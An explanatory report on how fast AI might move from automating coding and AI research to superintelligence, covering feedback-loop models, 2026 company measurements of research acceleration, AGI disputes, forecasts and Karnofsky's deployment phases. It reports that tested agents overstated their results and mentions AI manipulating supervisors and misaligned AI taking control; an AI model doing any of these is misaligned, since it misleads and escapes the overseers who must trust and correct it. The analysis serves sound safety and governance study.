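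AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the same forecasters' earlier model, replaces the superhuman coder with an automated coder, which has to be as productive by itself as today's human coders would be without AI. In the notation above, A has to equal H, so this is Cotra's parity applied to coding alone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group also describes the automated coder as able to replace the entire coding staff, which sounds stronger than parity, since a company at parity might still lose a lot by dismissing its engineers.

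The new superhuman AI researcher must be an automated coder with excellent "research taste", which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains as skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It must match a staff of researchers who are all as good as the best one, but no longer has to be 30 times as fast and as numerous. This is beyond parity, since no real company has such a staff. The project says it would make all human researchers obsolete. Whether it also meets Cotra's test for supremacy depends on how much the remaining people would slow it down.

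The final milestones go beyond research. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project means this by "AGI" when it has to use the word, a far stricter standard than matching a typical person. To qualify, a system with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence must exceed the best human at the same jobs by the margin in the last row of the table, although the new model compares it with what a typical person would achieve after professional training. Remote jobs exclude physical work such as repairing a furnace, so a system could be superintelligent by this test before AI production reached adequacy.

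### Automation compared with capability

Automation milestones cover several things that capability levels leave out. A system might match the best researcher on every test and still change very little if its developer could afford to run only three copies. The AI 2027 definitions therefore specify the number of copies, their speed and a computing budget. They also allow for uneven abilities by counting a weakness only to the extent that it slows the work. These milestones are more relevant than capability levels to how fast AI will improve and how far it still depends on people.

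A company can speed up enormously without reaching adequacy, however. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the share of research tasks that AI can do, f, and calculates the gain in labour as

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

In a note by Thomas Kwa, researchers work twice as fast when 50 per cent of their tasks are automated, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent, because they can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Kwa deliberately made the conservative assumption that the share never reaches 100 per cent and that no task can substitute for another. Removing the humans would then stop all research even at 99 per cent, because the remaining tasks would go undone. A government that prepared for very fast progress only after adequacy, when AI can continue research without humans, might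 therefore act too late.

Automation milestones have another weakness, which is that they depend on events nobody will bring about. Researchers can estimate the loss from removing the AIs by having some developers work without them. Asking developers is unreliable, and the AI Futures Project cites a METR trial in which people consistently overestimated how much AI had helped them. The loss from removing the humans is much harder to measure, and it depends on how long they are gone. Agents might carry on for a week with the instructions their supervisors left, then go wrong in the second month. A company could give its agents a single research project and bar staff from touching it for six months, but the agents would still be using computers, code and research plans that people maintained for everyone else.

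## How long could each phase last?

The length of a phase depends on how far apart its two milestones are and how fast AI improves between them. Bostrom expresses that speed as the effort put into improving the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. He also describes a crossover, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than outside people do. This crossover is similar to Cotra's parity in AI research.

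Before the crossover, research effort grows about as fast as developers can hire people and buy chips. Afterwards it grows mainly as the AI improves, and the length of the later phases depends largely on whether the difficulty of further progress rises faster than the effort.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Economists' models of research turn this comparison into a formula. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a given set of chips, and let C be all the research done so far:

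S = C^r

The exponent r stands for the returns to research. To double S, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Once AI does all the research, though, the workforce grows in step with S, so it has doubled too. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.5, the factor is 0.79 and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows down. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better, and if the first takes six months, the rest go as follows.

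| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |

The starting pace matters as much as r, because an intelligence explosion that starts fast could get through a phase quickly even if it slows down from the start. If full automation makes research ten times as fast on the first day, the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. Even with r at 0.7, all ten doublings then take only 2.7 years.

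A jump of this kind is possible because a developer can run so many copies of its AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so those chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

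### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take their values of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and two of the three include values below 1.

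Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates to calculate how fast AI would improve after full automation if nothing else slowed it down. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress, and each later one would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as it does now.

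The calculation splits r into the ratio of two quantities, λ and β. Here λ is how strongly progress responds to having more researchers at the same time, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. Growth models normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, as in the simpler formula above, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so the phase would still be short.

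Other problems with the data are harder to correct. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, improves performance a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. However, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

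### What fixed computing power does to the result

Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a company cannot copy chips as it copies software. What happens when the AI workforce grows but the stock of chips does not depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose it replaces them badly, as in this formula:

research progress = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)

With one unit each of labour and compute, progress is 1. With 10,000 units of labour and still one of compute, progress is just under 2, and more labour could never raise it past 2. If labour can easily replace compute, as in a formula that averages the square roots of the two inputs and then squares the average, the same 10,000 units of labour raise progress about 2,550-fold.

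*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines which case is closer to the truth. In its baseline model, labour substitutes for compute well enough to permit an explosion. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of the largest training runs, labour does not substitute well enough. Which model is closer to the truth therefore depends on how much a researcher can learn about a large system from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs with some success, and AI researchers might get better at it, but the benefits of some methods appear only at full scale.

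### Effective compute and four routes

The stock of chips is not actually fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

One estimate, rounded down, is that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms) grows tenfold a year, which would be a factor of ten billion over ten years. Some estimates put algorithmic gains at sixfold a year, which would double the yearly increase. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given task to about a quarter each year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

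It is much less certain how this translates into the length of each phase. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one equal step of capability, AI advances one step a year, and a phase lasts as many years as it has steps. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same phase could take a fraction of that time. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, and describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

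| Route | How it could lead to superintelligence | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data, and more and faster copies | High-quality text may run out this decade; investment, energy and chip supply may not keep up |
| New methods | Systems that learn continually, use less data or build better models of the world | Nobody can schedule a breakthrough; discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones |
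| Groups of AIs | Many AGIs divide the work, like a research institute or a market | Coordination takes effort; near-identical copies may gain little from working together |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves the designs, training data and organisation of later AI | Experiments and chip-making take time; good tests of superhuman work do not exist |

The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one helps the others, so an obstacle to one route need not lengthen the phase much. For example, a shortage of human-written text would hurt scaling first. Developers could respond with simulations or filtered AI-generated data, though naively training a model on its own output can make it worse. A method that learns from less data would also ease the shortage. Other obstacles affect several routes. If AI trained mainly on human concepts cannot form new ones, a larger model might have the same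 defect, and so might every member of a group of AIs. However, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups could still get far beyond AGI.

Their definition of superintelligence requires a system to do about 200,000 years of expert work in a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run at least two million copies of an expert-level system as soon as it existed, so the developer would have enough labour on the first day. The time to superintelligence would then depend on whether those copies could tackle problems that no individual expert can, and on how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

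### The time each round takes

A feedback loop proceeds in rounds, because people or AI systems must design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that the usual models neglect it.

Ord illustrates its importance with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. After four years, there have been infinitely many doublings. The model reaches infinity only because the length of each round shrinks towards zero. If every round must take at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and growth stays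 finite no matter how much each round achieves.

Frontier training runs can take three months or more. In the table above, when r is 1.5, the tenth doubling takes three weeks. A company that needed three months per round would have to make its software 16 times better in one round to keep to that schedule. Some rounds are far shorter, because an AI can take only seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds a model. But Ord expects such gains to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves.

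Ord therefore divides an intelligence explosion into four phases. At first, AI improves at a steady percentage rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the rate climbs. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a new, much faster percentage rate. Finally, AI's intelligence levels off, perhaps because of limits on chips, algorithms or training data, and possibly well below the physical maximum.

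These phases would be hard to recognise while they were happening, because growth figures alone would not show how much longer an acceleration would last. Ord shows that monthly growth could rise from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity in a finite time, even though it would look like the start of growth that does. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

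### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025 that combines many of these factors and simulates them thousands of ways. It has three stages: AI automates coding, then acquires research taste, then improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Faster coding helps less and less as the stages progress because the company developing the AI runs short of computing power for experiments. The speed of the last two stages therefore depends mostly on how quickly research taste improves.

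With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, better research taste alone does not cause an explosion in the typical simulation. If only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 per cent longer than the last, though in 38 per cent of simulations each doubling would take less time. Growth in computing power and further gains in coding also speed up progress, and the model gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three.

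Lifland used his judgement to raise these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the rest of the economy. He gave a median of two years for the passage and an 80th percentile of about ten years in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier. At the short end of this range, there would be no time to set up a new institution, while a ten-year takeoff would span several elections.

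The interview also contains a warning against estimating a phase's length by subtracting median dates. Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was three years after his median date for automated coding, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. This is possible because both forecasts have a long tail of late outcomes. Suppose that coding automation is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 20 years, and that the next phase is equally likely to last 6 months, 1 year or 12 years. The median start is year 3 and the median length is one year, but the median of the nine possible end dates is year 13. Subtracting the median dates would therefore give a length of ten years instead of one.

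The new model also put coding automation later than AI 2027's model had. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved by about five years, and AI Futures Project breaks the change down as follows:

| Cause | Added time |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower assumed growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as a separate input | about 1 year |
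| New estimates for other settings, mostly about how fast AI masters longer tasks | about 1 year |

Part of the two-year item came from mistakes in the old model, which did not account for software progress getting harder and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could code on its own. So corrections to the model moved the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. This is a reason to treat the takeoff figures with caution too, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates.

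Kokotajlo also questions the model's result that takeoff tends to be faster when the automated coder arrives early, which occurs because the same favourable settings speed up both. He argues that if the coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and whatever method finally works might improve extremely fast on them.

### Phases in the physical world

Software can improve in weeks, but the phases that end with self-sufficient AI also require factories, robots and power stations. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought proposed that an "industrial explosion" would pass through three stages. Davidson and Will MacAskill revisit these stages in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

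In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar thought this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, because workers getting expert instructions from AI through an earpiece can do jobs that used to require long training. In the second stage, robots and automated factories build more of themselves without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that the full set of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year at first. The third stage relies on atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products atom by atom. They speculated that such machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

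Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. Factories that can build a second set of factories double output without any new ideas, whereas software improves only through new ideas. Natural resources limit industrial growth. A million tonnes of machinery that doubled every week would weigh about three-quarters as much as the Earth after a year, so a stage of weekly doublings would have to be brief.

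The first stage could be the slowest to start, since people have to accept the instructions and firms have to reorganise around them. AI also still depends on people during this stage. If research produced superintelligence in two years and robot factories took ten, then for eight years the world would have AI that could outthink everyone but still needed people to maintain its power supply.

### The case for longer phases

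The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, agree that sustained hyperbolic growth (growth that would become infinite at a definite date) is a strong assumption. They note that growth in natural systems usually levels off long before that.

The sceptics are right that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The usual reply is that an automated research workforce could grow much faster than any human one has. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and Chan and colleagues calculate that at today's rate of efficiency gains an automated workforce would do so in months or years. But they concede that economists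 have only checked their models of research progress against growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether the models hold at such speeds.

Tasks that are hard to automate are another reason to expect delay. Under Thomas Kwa's formula from the previous section, a company that automates 90 per cent of its research tasks works at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does those tasks. This limit rises as the company automates more of them. Davidson and other economists have shown that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite these bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues accept that there is no data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they matter.

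These arguments are strong against infinite growth but weaker against short phases. AI needs to improve by only a finite amount to get from one milestone to the next. If full automation speeds up progress enough at the start, AI could reach the next milestone quickly despite diminishing returns. For a phase to last decades, the initial speedup would also have to be small, most plausibly because there isn't enough computing power for experiments.

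The delay could also differ between fields. An AI that changes a training method can measure within hours or days whether the next model learns faster. In biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow. Many kinds of judgement have no agreed measure of success, especially once the AI does better work than its examiners. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall recursive improvement or send it in the wrong direction. AI might therefore pass the milestones in AI research within months but still need years to become superhuman at nearly everything else.

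## Which phase is the world in now?

In the autumn of 2026, measurements from three leading AI companies showed how far AI had taken over building better AI. Most of the data concern AI research, and far less is known about AI production. Nobody has run a test that would settle whether AGI exists.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that the share of research tasks its coding agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

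Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Success would rise if researchers learned what agents do well, even if the agents stayed the same, and it would fall if researchers handed over harder tasks.

People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

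OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. This resembles Cotra's test for parity, the point at which a team would rather lose all its people than its AIs. The median researcher was far from that point, although people may not answer a hypothetical question about losing their colleagues very accurately.

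METR, an outside organisation, spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though METR considered that share very uncertain.

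If both central figures are right, one can estimate what Anthropic would lose without its newer AI:

speed-up due to AI: (1.9 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.72

loss from removing it: 0.72 ÷ 1.9 = 38%

Removing all AI would cause a somewhat larger loss, since older models were already helping in 2025, but the loss would probably still be well below the 80 per cent that corresponds to AI 2027's superhuman coder. METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

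The estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and unusually slow progress before October 2025 may have made the later acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would give other developers a roadmap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

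In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes its evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior staff and an index built on 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human edits. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091 before. That is 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and half a year of data could easily be too little to detect a real speed-up of that size.

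At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of its recent models to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps develop later AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier, and that he did not explain how DeepMind applies recursive self-improvement. His remark is therefore weak evidence against the October finding. AI could have helped with every recent model without speeding up progress enough for the index to show it.

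OpenAI tracks frontier models on its own version of a public capability index, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the result. The three companies' figures compare as follows.

| Company | Recent rate of progress | Rate it is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models since October 2025 | Its models before then | 1.9 |
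| Google DeepMind | 0.118 points a month since April 2026 | 0.091 points a month before then | 1.3, not significant |
| OpenAI | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 | 1.2 |

The indices differ, and OpenAI's ratio is the weakest of the three because it compares two organisations' estimates over overlapping periods. METR's full range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3, so the companies' true speed-ups could be much closer together than they appear in the table.

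### Tests of research without people

These figures measure how much AI helps researchers. Outside groups have also tested what AI can do without them by giving agents whole research problems. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

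In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the same experiment, explains that ordinary benchmarks leave out such work because they need easily verified answers. Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach.

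METR compared costs instead, using a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent gain in speed, and gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while two others made no real progress. AI was cheaper than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Agents could therefore compete with people on small improvements but fell behind on larger ones. All these tests used models that their developers have since replaced.

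### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI's progress towards such work is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which an AI model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. A four-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run, and it does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in four hours.

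METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the horizon was about 16 hours at 50 per cent success, according to Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Naam puts it at four hours for 80 per cent. A curve with b equal to 1 fits both figures. If it held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95 per cent only on tasks of up to 50 minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of up to ten minutes.

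Horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the measure was failing to separate the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few to show where its ability ended, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, replies that the tasks are too easy only for measuring horizons at 50 per cent success and still leave plenty of room at 80 per cent. That is a good reason to report both figures, but the upper end of the 50 per cent estimate remains uncertain.

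In November METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task models had to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

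The horizon depends heavily on how easily an AI can check its own work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's set for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and two or three times shorter than on METR's set for a random sample of AI companies' internal tasks. The same model's horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between the two kinds of work.

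Agents do better on checkable tasks because they can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so they usually catch and fix their mistakes. In Greenblatt's trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On a hard AI research task they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Most AI research needs either that kind of judgement or expensive experiments, so the ability to do years of work on checkable software would not be enough to automate the field.

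Naam uses the companies' own data to argue that the usual charts are misleading. At 80 per cent success, Naam calculates time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI on real internal tasks, whereas estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. This gap is much larger than Greenblatt's factor of two or three, partly because Greenblatt's comparison is at 50 per cent success. Task length is also measured differently, since METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times as fast.

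### The dispute over whether AGI exists

In October 2025 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a chief technology officer at Google, said "We already have AGI" in an interview for Hindustan Times' *Neural Dispatch* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay he wrote with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, argues that language models can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained them for, and that this generality is the essential part of AGI even if the models make many mistakes. By that definition AGI has existed for years. Morris and colleagues meant much the same when they rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI.

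Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and does not think one exists. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that he has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Hardly any person could pass that test, so it is far stricter than requiring an AI to match a typical person.

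People who doubt that AGI exists also point to AI's uneven abilities. In 2025 AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* reports that a few months later, leading chatbots advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, even though he needed to take his car there. Such a mistake counts against the claim that AGI exists if AGI must have every ordinary ability, but matters much less if AGI only has to be general.

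Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis could therefore agree completely about what today's models can do. If AGI only has to match a typical person, whether it exists is a question of fact. The software results far exceed that standard, but they cover one field, and many other abilities still lack good tests.

### Forecasts of the next boundaries

Forecasts for the next milestones range from 2027 to 2050. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the research firm Gladstone AI for an October 2026 report expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026),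 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecasts are conditional on this happening by 2100.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Full recursive self-improvement | During 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
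| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and in winning wars | Late 2034 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | Beating 90th-percentile professionals | 2047 |
| Experts on the panel | Beating 90th-percentile professionals | 2050 |

Cotra and Greenblatt each forecast dates for more than one milestone, which shows how much the choice of milestone matters. Both put the production milestone later than the research one, Cotra by about two and a half years and Greenblatt by nearly four. Their dates for research parity, by which they mean nearly the same thing, are only a year apart.

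The choice of milestone explains much less of the gap between these forecasters and the panel. Greenblatt's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is roughly mid-2034, about three and a half years after the median for research parity. That milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet the panel's experts chose 2050, over 15 years later. The milestones therefore account for at most three and a half of the 19 years between Greenblatt's date for research parity and the experts' date. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Greenblatt's forecasts date from March and the panel's from April and May, so more recent news does not explain Greenblatt's shorter timelines.

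In Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, though his group's later model put coding automation further off. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because an AI that reliably does thousands of short tasks may greatly speed up research even if it can't do a long one.

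### Where the boundaries stand

AI has passed the level that Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. It has also passed the second and third levels of OpenAI's scale, Reasoners and Agents. It has probably reached the fourth, Innovators, because that level requires only that AI can aid in invention, and one of OpenAI's researchers credits an agent with key insights.

AI research has not reached parity. OpenAI's staff would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep their agents, but parity requires that they be willing to give up all of them. At DeepMind, people still edit most code changes. Full automation and superintelligence are further off. AI is not self-sufficient either, because AI production has not reached adequacy: chip factories, mines and power stations would soon stop without their workers.

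Adequacy in AI research is harder to judge. Even very slow progress without people would count as adequate, and agents working alone have now made small improvements to training methods. But people chose those problems, built the test environments and kept the computers running, and each run was short. Companies are unlikely to test adequacy directly by having their researchers stop work. It is also unknown whether AI now matches a typical person at most cognitive tasks, though better tests could answer that without stopping anyone's work.

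## What alignment and governance work does each phase call for?

AI now speeds up AI research but cannot yet replace the people who do it. People who assign alignment and governance work to phases mostly treat a phase like this as a time to prepare. They disagree about who must prepare and what must be ready before AI becomes much more capable.

### A careful company and an international monitor

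In 2022 Holden Karnofsky analysed what he calls the deployment problem: how and when to build and release powerful AI without knowing how safe it will be or how close rivals are to releasing their own. He imagines a leading company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagines an international agency, IAIA, that tracks such projects and tries to stop the dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed body. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are competent, mean well and trust each other, and that the world is otherwise much as it was in 2022.

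If Magma deploys its AI, the AI may be misaligned and take control, but if Magma holds back, a less careful company may deploy something worse.

Phase 1 lasts until Magma has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma's main task is therefore alignment, but it also has to secure its computers against its own AI and against thieves who want the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It should seek deals with other companies, even mergers, so that each has less reason to rush. It should also freely share whatever helps everyone reduce the risk, such as a demonstration of an AI manipulating its supervisors.

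IAIA monitors every major project, checks that companies test their systems and guard their secrets, and spreads safety knowledge. It could shut a project down if it had legal powers, but otherwise it can only endorse careful companies and criticise careless ones. Knowledge that helps prevent misalignment often also helps build powerful AI, so Karnofsky would have both organisations share some of it with cautious companies without publishing it. He does not settle how to tell which companies are cautious.

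In phase 2, Magma has safe and powerful AI, but others may still deploy misaligned AI. Magma uses its systems to align stronger ones, find and patch security flaws, and look for signs of misaligned AI at work. Selling them widely also makes it harder for dangerous systems to earn money and gain influence. IAIA can use the same systems to enforce agreements, and it can require any AI above a given capability to do as well on alignment tests as the best known methods allow. Misuse also becomes a bigger concern, because an aligned system might help its user do something terrible, so Magma should train its AI to refuse dangerous requests.

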